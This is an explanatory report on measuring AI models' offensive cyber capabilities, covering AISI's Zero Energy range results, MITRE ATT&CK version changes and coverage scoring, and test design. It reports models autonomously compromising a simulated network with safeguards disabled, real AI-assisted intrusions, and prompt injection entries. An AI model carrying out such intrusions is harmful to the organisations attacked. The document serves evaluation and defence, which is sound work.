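AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate systems for its corporate, management and research networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details for the company's Windows domains. It has to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator without instructions on how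 to do so.

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

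Several conditions made the attack easier or limit what the result means:

- The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
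- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The router mistake matters most for a claim about chains, because it removed a stage the designers had meant to include. The 12 successes therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could have completed that stage. But real networks also contain configuration mistakes, and a capable attacker will use them.

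Even with these conditions, the result is strong evidence about this network. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. But all 12 runs tested the same task, and a model might do much worse on a network with different software or with people monitoring it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the models as able to compromise "a more secure network without human help", which is a narrower claim than saying they could compromise most companies.

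The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is the clearest sign that technique scores can miss something important. They scored within six percentage points of each other on Irregular's separate network tasks, but one never solved Zero Energy and the other solved it in every run that finished. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two tests came from different organisations and used different tasks. Irregular also found larger gaps elsewhere, such as 85% against 100% on separate vulnerability tasks. Still, nobody could have predicted such a large difference on Zero Energy from those scores.

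### Capability is only part of risk

Even a test of a complete attack doesn't show whether anyone would use the model that way or how much harm would follow. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* argues that evaluators too often treat success on a task as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A capability test identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate and nothing about the consequences.

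How often attackers use a capability depends on whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill, and helps them avoid defences. The harm it causes depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or lets more people become attackers.

Phishing is the main example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models write fluent emails cheaply. Another organisation's count fell suddenly in March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domains. If losing free domains reduces phishing more than cheap writing increases it, the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't what limited phishing. The paper acknowledges that slow adoption of language models could also explain the figures.

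Researchers who test how convincingly a model writes scam emails may have been testing the wrong skill. The paper cites Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails would be of little use to these scammers.

The paper dates from 2025, and there is now less reason to doubt adoption. Anthropic's data includes hundreds of attackers who used AI, and GTG-1002 used it for most of an operation. Low costs also make adoption more likely. At $168 per run, an attacker could try a hundred networks for $16,800, so even a low success rate might be profitable. But the paper's underlying argument still holds, because technique scores and range results don't measure how many people will attack or whom they will choose. Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models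 it tested could help a human attacker.

Better tests can supply some of the missing information. Sperisen and colleagues recommend environments with active defenders, which would show whether a model's attacks still work when defenders respond. They also saw one model use another model's progress on a target, which saved it time and money. A model that can't complete the early stages may therefore still be dangerous on a network that someone else has already broken into.

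### Finding where a chain breaks

Scenario tests also have a weakness, because a failed run may not show why the model failed. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

Knowing where a model stopped may not show why it stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a model may stall because it lacks the cyber skill for a step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Results by technique can help separate these explanations. Suppose a model usually stops at step 12, where it has to steal credentials. The evaluator can start it at that step, with everything it should have learned by then. If it succeeds, it probably has the skill and went wrong earlier,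 perhaps by losing track of a password. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill for that technique.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to record difficulty step by step. Before testing any model, the designers rate each step for five capabilities, such as reconnaissance, exploit development and operational security. They rate a sixth, planning and orchestration, once for the whole scenario. The ratings usually run from 0 to 10 and refer to difficulty for humans. If a step has ratings c₁ to c₅, its score is:

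step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Because of the exponentials, the hardest capability largely determines a step's score. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the rest scores 3.2, although its five ratings average about 1. The total combines the step scores in the same way and adds a fifth of the planning rating, so it is never lower than the score of the hardest step.

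Irregular applied this method to a ten-step exercise that MITRE's researchers had based on APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step was lateral movement, at 3.4, while one of the collection steps scored 0.8. The whole scenario scored 5.4, including about 0.8 for planning. These scores depend on the designers' judgement and are set before any model attempts the exercise. But if a model fails only at lateral movement, the evaluator can see that it failed at the hardest step.

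A result for one technique can therefore matter far more than the average. In the twenty-step attack where 19 steps always succeed and one never does, a model that learns the missing technique goes from never finishing to always finishing, but its coverage of the current Enterprise matrix would rise by one entry in 706, or about 0.14 percentage points.

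## What happens when the catalogue changes, or has no entry for what an AI does?

A coverage score can change without anyone running the model again, because MITRE revises ATT&CK every spring and autumn. A new release can add entries, replace them, or keep an ID but change its meaning. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Sync*, most projects that depend on ATT&CK use the release that was current during their development and quickly fall behind. 3CB, for example, uses a version that MITRE replaced in October 2024.

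### How entries change

According to MITRE's *Version History*, the twice-yearly releases raise the main version number, for instance from 19 to 20, while smaller releases raise the number after the dot and mostly correct errors. MITRE keeps old versions online, so evaluators can still look up what an ID meant when someone used it.

Three kinds of change matter most for scores:

- MITRE **revokes** an entry when another one replaces it. In version 19, for example, it revoked Default Credentials, a technique in the matrix for industrial control systems, and replaced it with a sub-technique of a new technique, Insecure Credentials.
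- MITRE **deprecates** an entry when it stops using it and doesn't replace it.
- An entry is **rescoped** if it keeps its ID but covers different behaviour. This isn't one of MITRE's official terms, and it is the easiest change to miss.

Deprecation isn't always permanent. MITRE brought back a mobile technique in version 20 that had last appeared in version 11.

The table shows how the Enterprise matrix has grown since 3CB came out and how this changes the share of techniques that 3CB's 15 tasks could cover.

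| Version | Released | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | 3CB's tested coverage of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | April 2024 | 14 | 202 | 435 | 7.4% at most |
| 18 | October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 | 6.9% at most |
| 19 | April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 | 6.8% at most |
| 20 | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 | 6.6% at most |

The fall from 7.4% to 6.6% is small, but the totals don't show every change. Versions 18 and 19 both have 475 sub-techniques, although MITRE revoked some and added others in between. Version 20's release notes list no revoked or deprecated Enterprise techniques, so moving results from version 19 to version 20 mainly means using a larger denominator.

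### One tactic becomes two

The biggest recent change came in version 19, when MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion by the attacker's intent. Stealth now covers hiding from security tools that are still running, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking those tools. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists 31 techniques under Stealth and 18 under Defense Impairment in version 20.

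Most of the old Defense Evasion techniques moved to one of two tactics, but a few moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation instead, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software. SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, therefore slightly overstated the change when it told its customers that every reference to Defense Evasion now needs to point to one of those two tactics.

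The split reduces 3CB's coverage of tactics from 14 out of 14 to probably 14 out of 15. Its debugger challenge fits Stealth, which now includes Debugger Evasion. Its sign challenge could arguably fit Defense Impairment, which includes Subvert Trust Controls. But 3CB's results list that challenge under a Resource Development ID, and no other task covers Resource Development, so one of these two tactics has no task whichever label the challenge gets.

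MITRE also broke up Impair Defenses (T1562), one of the largest techniques under the old tactic. It merged the parent technique and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). The other sub-techniques got new IDs under Defense Impairment, and several became techniques.

| Behaviour | Version 18 | Versions 19 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Impairing defences in general | T1562 | T1685 |
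| Disabling or changing security tools | T1562.001 | T1685 |
| Blocking the signals that tools rely on | T1562.006 | T1685 |
| Disabling or changing a system's firewall | T1562.004 | T1686 |
| Restarting a machine in safe mode, where fewer defences run | T1562.009 | T1688 |
| Forcing a system to use an older, weaker version of a feature | T1562.010 | T1689 |
| Stopping a machine from recording typed commands | T1562.003 | T1690 |

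### The same runs, different scores

Suppose an evaluator using the any-child rule found that two models each met the success threshold on 40 techniques in version 18, including Impair Defenses. Under Impair Defenses, Model A could disable security tools, change the firewall, restart in safe mode, force a downgrade and stop the recording of commands, while Model B could only disable security tools. Each model's other 39 techniques are unchanged between the two versions.

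| | Version 18 | Version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40/216 = 18.5% | 44/222 = 19.8% |
| Model B | 40/216 = 18.5% | 40/222 = 18.0% |
| Either model, if nobody translates T1562 | 40/216 = 18.5% | 39/222 = 17.6% |

The models tied in April but differ in May, although neither did anything new. In this case the later result is more informative, because A could do more than B. But someone who compared A's old score with a newer model's score under version 19 might mistake part of the difference for progress.

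The merger can also reduce a score. On a flat count, a model that passed both T1562.001 and T1562.006 goes from two passes to one. Under the mean-of-children rule, both results may disappear, because they now belong to a parent technique, T1685, and the rule averages only the parent's sub-techniques.

A reused ID is harder to notice than a missing one. Stealth took over Defense Evasion's old ID, TA0005, while Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* warns that searches for TA0005 will still find matches, but for a narrower set of behaviours. In Elastic's software, each stored alert keeps the label it had when it was created, so a search for TA0005 can return old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts together. A database of model runs sorted by tactic ID would mix the two tactics in the same way, without any error message.

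### Published results that use the old labels

Anthropic's study of banned accounts used version 18 of ATT&CK, which was already out of date when the study came out in June 2026. Guru and colleagues report that 84.4% of the accounts used Defense Evasion and 54.9% used Impair Defenses, two labels that are no longer in ATT&CK.

The published figures can be partly translated into the new tactics. Impair Defenses appeared in 54.9% of accounts, and all its successors come under Defense Impairment, so at least 54.9% of accounts used that tactic. The 2026 figure for Obfuscated Files or Information, 64.7%, is likewise a minimum for Stealth, which now includes that technique. Both techniques used to come under Defense Evasion. Their percentages add up to 119.6%, which is 35.2 points more than the 84.4% of accounts that used Defense Evasion, so at least 35% of accounts used both techniques. Exact figures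 for the two new tactics would require going back to the accounts.

Older studies have the same problem. 3CB and the study of hacking groups by Saha and colleagues both used version 15.1. Ryan and colleagues labelled incident reports using a list of 211 techniques, fewer than version 18 had, so their list probably predates the split too. The findings about which techniques were common then are still valid, but comparing them with version 20 results requires some translation between versions.

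Evaluations of attacks on industrial systems need checking as well. In version 19, MITRE added sub-techniques to the industrial matrix for the first time and turned nine existing techniques into sub-techniques. An earlier result for one of those nine may now be listed at the wrong level.

### Translating between versions

The simplest solution is to use the same version of ATT&CK for every model in a comparison. Scores then change only if the tests or the models do, but that version will lack entries for newer behaviour. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the raw results, including what each model did in each run. Other people can then relabel the runs later, which they couldn't do from a percentage alone.

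When MITRE revokes an ID, its data includes a "revoked-by" link from the old entry to its replacement. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used these links in a July 2026 study of software flaws, which combined two sets of expert labels, one from 2021 covering about 840 flaws and a later one covering about 420. The two sets were written for different releases of ATT&CK, so the same behaviour could be labelled T1562 in one and have its successor's ID in the other.

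In training, this would have made the program treat one technique as two, each with only some of the examples. In testing, a correct answer could have counted as wrong if the program gave the new ID and the expert's label used the old one. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore followed the revoked-by links and rewrote every ID to match version 19.1 before they trained the program.

An evaluator of AI attackers would make the second error by comparing old labels with the output of a log-reading program that uses the current catalogue. The old label for the model's technique and the program's label could differ even if both were right.

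The order of translating and rolling up IDs also matters. T1562.009, the ID for restarting in safe mode, translates to T1688. If an evaluator first rolls it up to its parent, T1562, and then translates that, the result is T1685, and the model gets credit for disabling security tools, which it may never have done. Translating first avoids this error.

*Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes an editor that flags every label whose ID, name, description or recommended countermeasures have changed, and a person then reviews each one. MITRE also published a table for moving from the old tactic to the new ones, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026).

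### What the links can't recover

A revoked-by link points from one old entry to one new entry, so it works well when MITRE has only renamed or moved an entry, but badly when MITRE has split one. If an evaluator recorded only "T1562: passed", the link leads to T1685, although the model might have changed a firewall, which is now T1686. The evaluator can tell which entry applies only by checking the log.

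A rescoped entry has no such link, because MITRE hasn't revoked it. T1211 used to be Exploitation for Defense Evasion, the use of a software flaw to get past defences. It is now Exploitation for Stealth, and a new technique, Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687), covers the use of flaws to break defences. Hermes Codex advises people to move their old T1211 rules to T1687. That is right for an exploit that crashes a security tool, but wrong for one that gets past a tool that keeps working. Elastic tells users to remap their remaining Defense Evasion rules one at a time, according to what each behaviour is for.

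The links can't undo a merger either, since T1685 doesn't show which of the old entries a result came from. A deprecated entry has no replacement to link to. When MITRE adds an entry for behaviour that nobody labelled before, old results won't record that behaviour, even if the model did it in every run.

Translating between different catalogues is riskier still. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined a public database that assigns techniques to software flaws by following official links through two other catalogues, first CWE and then CAPEC. The database assigned at least one technique to 88.3% of 39,156 flaws from 2024, but the median labelled flaw got eight, and a fifth of all flaws got 20 or more. One technique, tricking a computer into running the wrong program by changing where it looks, appeared on 53% of labelled flaws. The researchers found no plausible reason for this except that one catalogue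 entry can link to many others.

For example, the database connected a flaw that lets attackers run scripts in a web page to 48 attack patterns, and through them to techniques that had nothing to do with it. Each link might be reasonable as a general statement that two things are related, but a chain of such statements says very little about a particular flaw. Revoked-by links are more reliable because they are supposed to mean replacement. (The database also still had a retired ID, T1562.003, among its most common labels.)

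### Does autonomy need its own entry?

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has no entries for three things that distinguish the most dangerous AI-assisted attackers: a model orchestrating a whole attack by itself, changing course in real time, and carrying out actions without human intervention. GTG-1002, for example, stood out for its orchestration rather than the techniques it used.

They want MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" for agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviour that connects several techniques, and they say Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. All their observations fitted existing entries, but they object that ATT&CK can describe each action but not who or what decided on it.

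Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an attacker who used commercial AI to break into 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI noticed a neighbouring industrial network although nobody had mentioned industrial systems to it. Dragos, an industrial security firm, considers this more remarkable than the sophistication of the attack. But an analyst using ATT&CK would presumably file what the AI did under Discovery, the same label as a search that a person had ordered.

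The opposing view is that ATT&CK should describe behaviour, whatever tool the attacker uses. Positive Technologies attributes this approach to MITRE, explaining that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports similar findings from research released around the Black Hat security conference in August.

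MITRE's new entries mostly follow this approach. Version 19 added Generate Content, which covers the fake emails, job postings, voices and videos that attackers prepare. The same label applies whether attackers create this material themselves, pay someone else to, or use AI, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. Social Engineering, also new, treats AI-generated voices as one of several ways to deceive people.

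Query Public AI Services (T1682) is an exception, because it names the tool. It covers attackers who ask a chatbot to help them research targets. Version 20 added entries for direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system malicious instructions or hides them in material the system will read. In those entries, the AI is the system being attacked. MITRE already had a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). ATLAS doesn't fill the gap Anthropic describes, which concerns AI as the attacker.

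Version 20 also added a campaign entry about an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, probably the operation Dragos describes. A campaign entry can explain in prose what happened and list the techniques used. But version 20 has the same 15 tactics and the same kinds of entry as version 19, so it doesn't include the cross-cutting categories that Anthropic wants.

The disagreement is partly about what each party can see. An AI company has the conversation and can check whether a person approved each step. The victim sees logins and commands, which may look the same whether or not a person approved them, so a defender has less use for a label about autonomy. But this can't be a decisive objection for MITRE, because it included *Query Public AI Services* (2026), which says that much of the behaviour it covers is invisible to the target and that ordinary controls can't easily prevent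 it.

A new ID for orchestration would be of limited use to evaluators. If MITRE added it as a technique, a simple coverage score would give it the same weight as looking up a computer's network settings. A cross-cutting tag would avoid that, but in most range tests the model works without human help, so every run in those tests would get the tag. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would both count as autonomous on Zero Energy, although only one of them could finish it. Evaluators need to know how far a model got and how much help it had, and they can record both without waiting for MITRE to change the catalogue.

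### Could ATT&CK register a method that a model invented?

A new method usually wouldn't need a new entry. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a server and uses it to break in, the existing technique for exploiting remote services covers the attack, and the model has invented a procedure within that technique. This keeps the catalogue manageable, but a model that discovers a new exploit gets the same credit in a coverage score as one that runs an old exploit from the internet. A list of technique IDs would also show little of the models' experiments and tool-building on Zero Energy.

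A model might also do something that fits no entry. MITRE can accept published red-team work, so a method seen only in a laboratory could still be added, but only if someone publishes it first. An AI company that discovers a dangerous new method in testing may have good reasons to keep the details private, and MITRE then couldn't document it from public sources.

Even after a behaviour has been reported publicly, MITRE can take more than two years to add an entry for it. Kimsuky, one of the two hacking groups listed under Query Public AI Services, used language models to identify think tanks and experts to target. Microsoft reported this on 14 February 2024, but MITRE didn't release the entry until 28 April 2026. AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time. Analysts may have recorded the behaviour under a broader entry in the meantime, and the delay might be shorter for a more alarming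 method.

Until the catalogue has an entry for an action, a labeller can choose the closest technique, use a parent technique without a sub-technique, or leave the action unlabelled. Choosing the closest technique makes the new method look like an old one, and leaving the action unlabelled omits it from the score. A coverage score could therefore be least likely to show a model's most original work.

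## How could an evaluation report results by technique without these errors?

Evaluators can avoid most of these errors by settling the purpose, the list of entries and the scoring rules before they test any model, and by publishing enough detail for readers to recalculate the scores. General guidance on AI evaluation is new. The US standards agency NIST issued a draft guide in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

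### Start with the decision

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model would help attackers do serious harm, but a bank's security team may only want to know which of its detection rules to check first. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to establish why they are testing, define precisely what they are measuring, and acknowledge what they leave out. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It is mainly about tests simpler than hacking exercises, but much of it applies to AI agents too.

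Evaluators should also specify in advance which results would change the decision. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Under the standard, companies would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. For credential theft, repeated success on a well-defended Windows machine might rule the capability in, but ruling it out would take much more evidence.

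An evaluation's purpose also determines which safeguards should be on. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before adding any safety measures, after adding them, and again close to release.

### Fix the catalogue, then draw the entries

The evaluator should name one version of ATT&CK and use it for every model. Government agencies already name the version when they describe real attacks. CISA's advisory on Volt Typhoon, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, states that its mapping uses version 14 of the Enterprise matrix.

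Betthauser, Liu and colleagues at Cisco (2026) also kept the hierarchy constant in *Lev-3B*. They trained a small model to classify security logs, using one revision of ATT&CK and one table assigning sub-techniques to parents. The model chooses among 130 parent techniques, and they point out that good results on these aren't evidence that it covers all 227 in the catalogue.

The denominator should include only the entries that apply to the platforms tested. If every task runs on Linux, dividing by all 706 Enterprise entries would count Windows-only behaviour as gaps in the model's ability.

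The evaluator then draws entries at random, perhaps with extra draws from a group that experts consider especially harmful. Publishing the drawn entries before anyone writes a task makes it harder to swap a difficult entry for an easy one.

### Write several tasks and read the logs

Each entry needs at least one easy, one medium and one hard task. Giving every entry a similar range of difficulty largely avoids the problem in *CritBench*, where the hard tasks cluster under a few tactics. Designers can make a task harder by lengthening a file, installing security software or blocking the best-known tool. They should rate each task's difficulty before any model attempts it, for example by estimating how long it would take an expert.

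Two people should then independently label each task with its intended technique. After the tests, they should read the logs and label the technique the model actually used, again independently. The evaluator should report how often their labels matched before they discussed their differences.

Reading the logs can change the results a great deal. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four public benchmarks. For 62% to 87% of captured flags, depending on the benchmark, they found evidence that the model had carried out an attack before it found the flag. In many of the other cases, the flag came from the target machine but the log showed no attack.

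Counting only the flags with an attack behind them lowered every model's score by between 17.4% and 22.6%. It also changed the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings (1 would mean the same order) was 0.60 overall and about zero on one benchmark. This rule is probably too strict in some cases. People checked 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and found that the model had worked out 115 of them, but the stricter scores give no credit for these.

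Milner and colleagues had no official solutions to compare with, so they could check that some attack took place but not that it was the one the designer intended. Evaluators who write their own tasks can check both. A keyword search of the commands cannot replace reading the whole run, because a simple detector of this kind picked out 28% of the flags backed by an attack and 29% of the unsupported ones.

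### What the summary should contain

A reader who sees only the first page of the results should find:

- tested and demonstrated coverage, each as a fraction with its denominator
- the success threshold, the roll-up rule and the rule for tasks with several labels
- the number of untested entries, separate from the number the model failed
- the number of tasks and runs per entry, and the uncertainty in each score
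- the exact model version, its tools, its spending limit, its safeguards and any active defenders
- the result on complete attacks, which the evaluator should not average with the rest

The full results for each task can go in an appendix or a data file.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) show in *Beyond Success Rate* how much the spending limit and the safeguards can affect results. They tested models on Cybench, a public set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions, with three attempts at each. DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 86% of attempts with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. Counting only the successes that cost $0.80 or less lowers this to 76%.

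Kassianik and colleagues report refusals next to success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 of its 117 attempts, or 9.4%, and all of its unsuccessful attempts were refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored 0%, which they warn isn't evidence that it lacks the ability. A heatmap would have shown the same blank squares for Fable as for a model that tried everything and failed.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can "conflate different notions of system performance". Evaluators who report results by technique should therefore also state whether each margin of error applies only to the tasks tested or to all tasks that use the technique.

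### Two invented models

This example uses an invented catalogue, models and results. The catalogue has three techniques with six lowest-level entries between them. Stealing stored passwords has three sub-techniques, tricking an employee has two, and sending data out of the network has none, so it counts as one entry itself.

The evaluator wrote an easy, a medium and a hard task for each entry except tricking an employee by phone, which they had no way to simulate. Each model attempted each task ten times, without safeguards. A model passed an entry if it succeeded in at least five of the ten runs on at least two of the three tasks.

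| Entry (invented data) | Model X: easy, medium, hard | Model Y: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Steal passwords from Windows memory | 10, 9, 6 (pass) | 9, 4, 0 (fail) |
| Steal passwords from a Windows account database | 10, 8, 5 (pass) | 8, 3, 0 (fail) |
| Steal passwords from Linux files | 10, 10, 7 (pass) | 10, 4, 1 (fail) |
| Trick an employee by email | 3, 0, 0 (fail) | 10, 7, 2 (pass) |
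| Trick an employee by phone | Untested | Untested |
| Send data out of the network | 4, 1, 0 (fail) | 10, 8, 3 (pass) |
| Complete attack | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Tested coverage is 5/6, or 83%. The roll-up rule determines which model scores higher on demonstrated coverage. In the next table, untested entries count as not demonstrated.

| Roll-up rule (invented data) | Model X | Model Y | Higher score |
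|---|---|---|---|
| Any child | 1/3 = 33% | 2/3 = 67% | Y |
| All children | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% | Tie |
| Mean of children | 33% | 50% | Y |
| Flat count | 3/6 = 50% | 2/6 = 33% | X |

An evaluator could honestly publish a headline that puts either model ahead. The average over all runs doesn't settle which one is, since X succeeded in 55% of its runs and Y in 53%.

The results for each task show why the rules give different answers. X is very good at stealing passwords and poor at everything else. This skill counts three times in the flat count because the catalogue happens to divide password theft into three entries. Y is weaker at stealing passwords, but it usually manages the easy version and can also do the other two things.

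Y's failures are also not clear-cut. It succeeded in four of ten runs on the medium Linux task, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. One more success would have given it a pass for that entry and tied the two models on the flat count. If the evaluator had required success on only one task per entry, Y would have passed all five tested entries and X still only three.

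In the complete attack, a model had to trick an employee by email, steal a password and send a file out. X never finished, stopping at the email eight times and at sending the file twice. Y finished three times. Password theft was its weakest skill, but the passwords on this network were poorly protected. This is only weak evidence that Y is better at complete attacks, because if the two models were equally good, all three successes would still go to Y about 11% of the time.

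Which model is more worrying depends on which attacker and network the decision concerns. X would give more help to an attacker who is already inside a well-protected network and needs a password, while Y would give more to one starting from outside a poorly protected network. A reader can work this out from the full table, but not from any of the four coverage scores.

### Irregular's taxonomy of skills

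Evaluators could also organise their results around something other than ATT&CK. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* sets out the list of skills that the company uses to design its own tests. The main part has five capabilities:

- gathering intelligence
- developing tools and malware
- running commands and using existing tools
- staying hidden, which it calls operational security
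- getting into systems, by finding and exploiting flaws or by deceiving people

A separate list covers domains, the settings in which someone applies these skills, such as mobile devices or industrial systems. The same skill can be very different in two domains. For example, learning about a company from the internet has little in common with mapping its network from the inside. A grid of capabilities against domains can show whether a model's skill carries over between domains. ATT&CK records some platforms, but it isn't designed to show this.

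The taxonomy also separates skills that can share one ATT&CK label: finding new flaws, writing code to exploit them, and recognising which known flaws affect a target. Irregular added the third skill in April 2025. The taxonomy also lists "cyber-strengths", which are rare advantages such as the ability to break common encryption. One cyber-strength could matter more than a hundred ordinary techniques, but a count of entries would not reflect that.

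The main drawback of Irregular's taxonomy is that it has no fixed total to measure coverage against. Irregular describes everything below the five top-level capabilities as examples, so a percentage of sub-skills covered would mean very little. The taxonomy also lacks ATT&CK's pages of real cases and detection advice, so a defender can't look up what to do about a result. It leaves out planning and orchestration because they aren't unique to cybersecurity, although poor planning often stops models in long attacks. Irregular's licence also bars others from using the taxonomy commercially or sharing adapted versions, which would make it an awkward basis for a common standard.

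### Attack Flow and the order of techniques

Attack Flow, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes how the steps of an attack depend on each other. A list of techniques doesn't show what made the next step possible or where a defender could have interrupted the attack (Cunningham and Robbins, *Attack Flow*, 2026).

A flow is a diagram made mostly of actions and arrows. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, an arrow between two actions means that the second can't happen until the first succeeds, not just that it happened later. An OR operator joins actions when only one has to succeed, and an AND operator joins them when they all have to. A condition describes the state of the world after an action and can have a branch for failure. In one of the Center's examples, an attacker who fails to get a password by email tries common passwords on many accounts instead.

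The complete attack in the invented example would be a short flow, with the three kinds of password theft joined by an OR. An evaluator could mark how many of a model's ten attempts reached each action and which branches they took. The survey *LLM agents security duality* lists a simpler measure, the share of predefined milestones that a model completes. Unlike a milestone score, a flow can show that a model failed at one step, found another route and carried on.

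Attack Flow also accepts actions that have no ATT&CK entry, so an evaluator can record a new method without labelling it as the nearest existing technique. But it can't replace a catalogue, because a flow describes one attack or campaign. It doesn't list what else to test or give a total against which to measure coverage. Two analysts might also draw the same run differently.

Version 4 of Attack Flow, released in July 2026, can use AI to draft a flow from a written report. It can also suggest missing techniques based on which ones tend to occur together. These suggestions are useful to an investigator who has seen only part of an intrusion, but in a capability test they could lead evaluators to credit a model with a technique it never used. Evaluators should therefore add a technique only if there is evidence of it in the log.

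The three systems complement each other. Designers can use Irregular's taxonomy to write tasks that need different skills, defenders can look up the results by ATT&CK ID, and evaluators can record the complete attacks in Attack Flow.

### What the scheme would cost

The 1,800 runs each model needs for a sample of 60 entries can be cheap. Kassianik and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's 117 attempts at Cybench cost $42.47, or about 36 cents each. At that price, 1,800 runs would cost about $650. Ten attempts at a complete attack could easily cost more than that, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168.

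People's time is the larger expense. At two working days each, the 180 tasks would take one person about a year and a half. If each log takes ten minutes to read, two people would spend a total of 600 hours reading the logs for one model.

AI labellers can reduce the second figure. Milner and colleagues had two models from different companies judge every run, and security researchers checked a tenth of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a model had carried out an attack and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had found the flag without one. With a similar arrangement, two people would each read 180 logs, which would take 60 hours in total. They would also read any other logs on which the AI labellers disagreed.

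An evaluator with less money should usually test fewer entries and keep the three tasks for each. Writing tasks for 20 entries instead of 60 would take about six months. But if a model passed half of the entries, the plausible range for the share it could pass across the whole catalogue would widen from 38–62% to 27–73%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open question whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice.

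### Keeping the tasks out of training data

Once an evaluator publishes a task, later models may learn its solution in training or find it on the web. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which agents solved 14.4% of challenges from a reused public benchmark but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, which would explain some of the gap. In the same study, giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

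Evaluators can check for memorised answers by asking a model the questions without the material needed to work out the answers. Kassianik and colleagues did this with a public set of questions about security logs, and some models answered a substantial number without access to the logs. This check can detect memorised answers, but it can miss a memorised method, because the model may still need the tools to apply it.

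Keeping the tasks private is safer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, although it begins with models that interpret images. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a proprietary set of tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, and running them through an AI company's servers exposes them to that company.

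A reasonable compromise is to publish one task per entry and keep the other two private. Readers can then judge the quality of the work from the published examples. If a new model does much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely explanation.

### How much detail is safe to release

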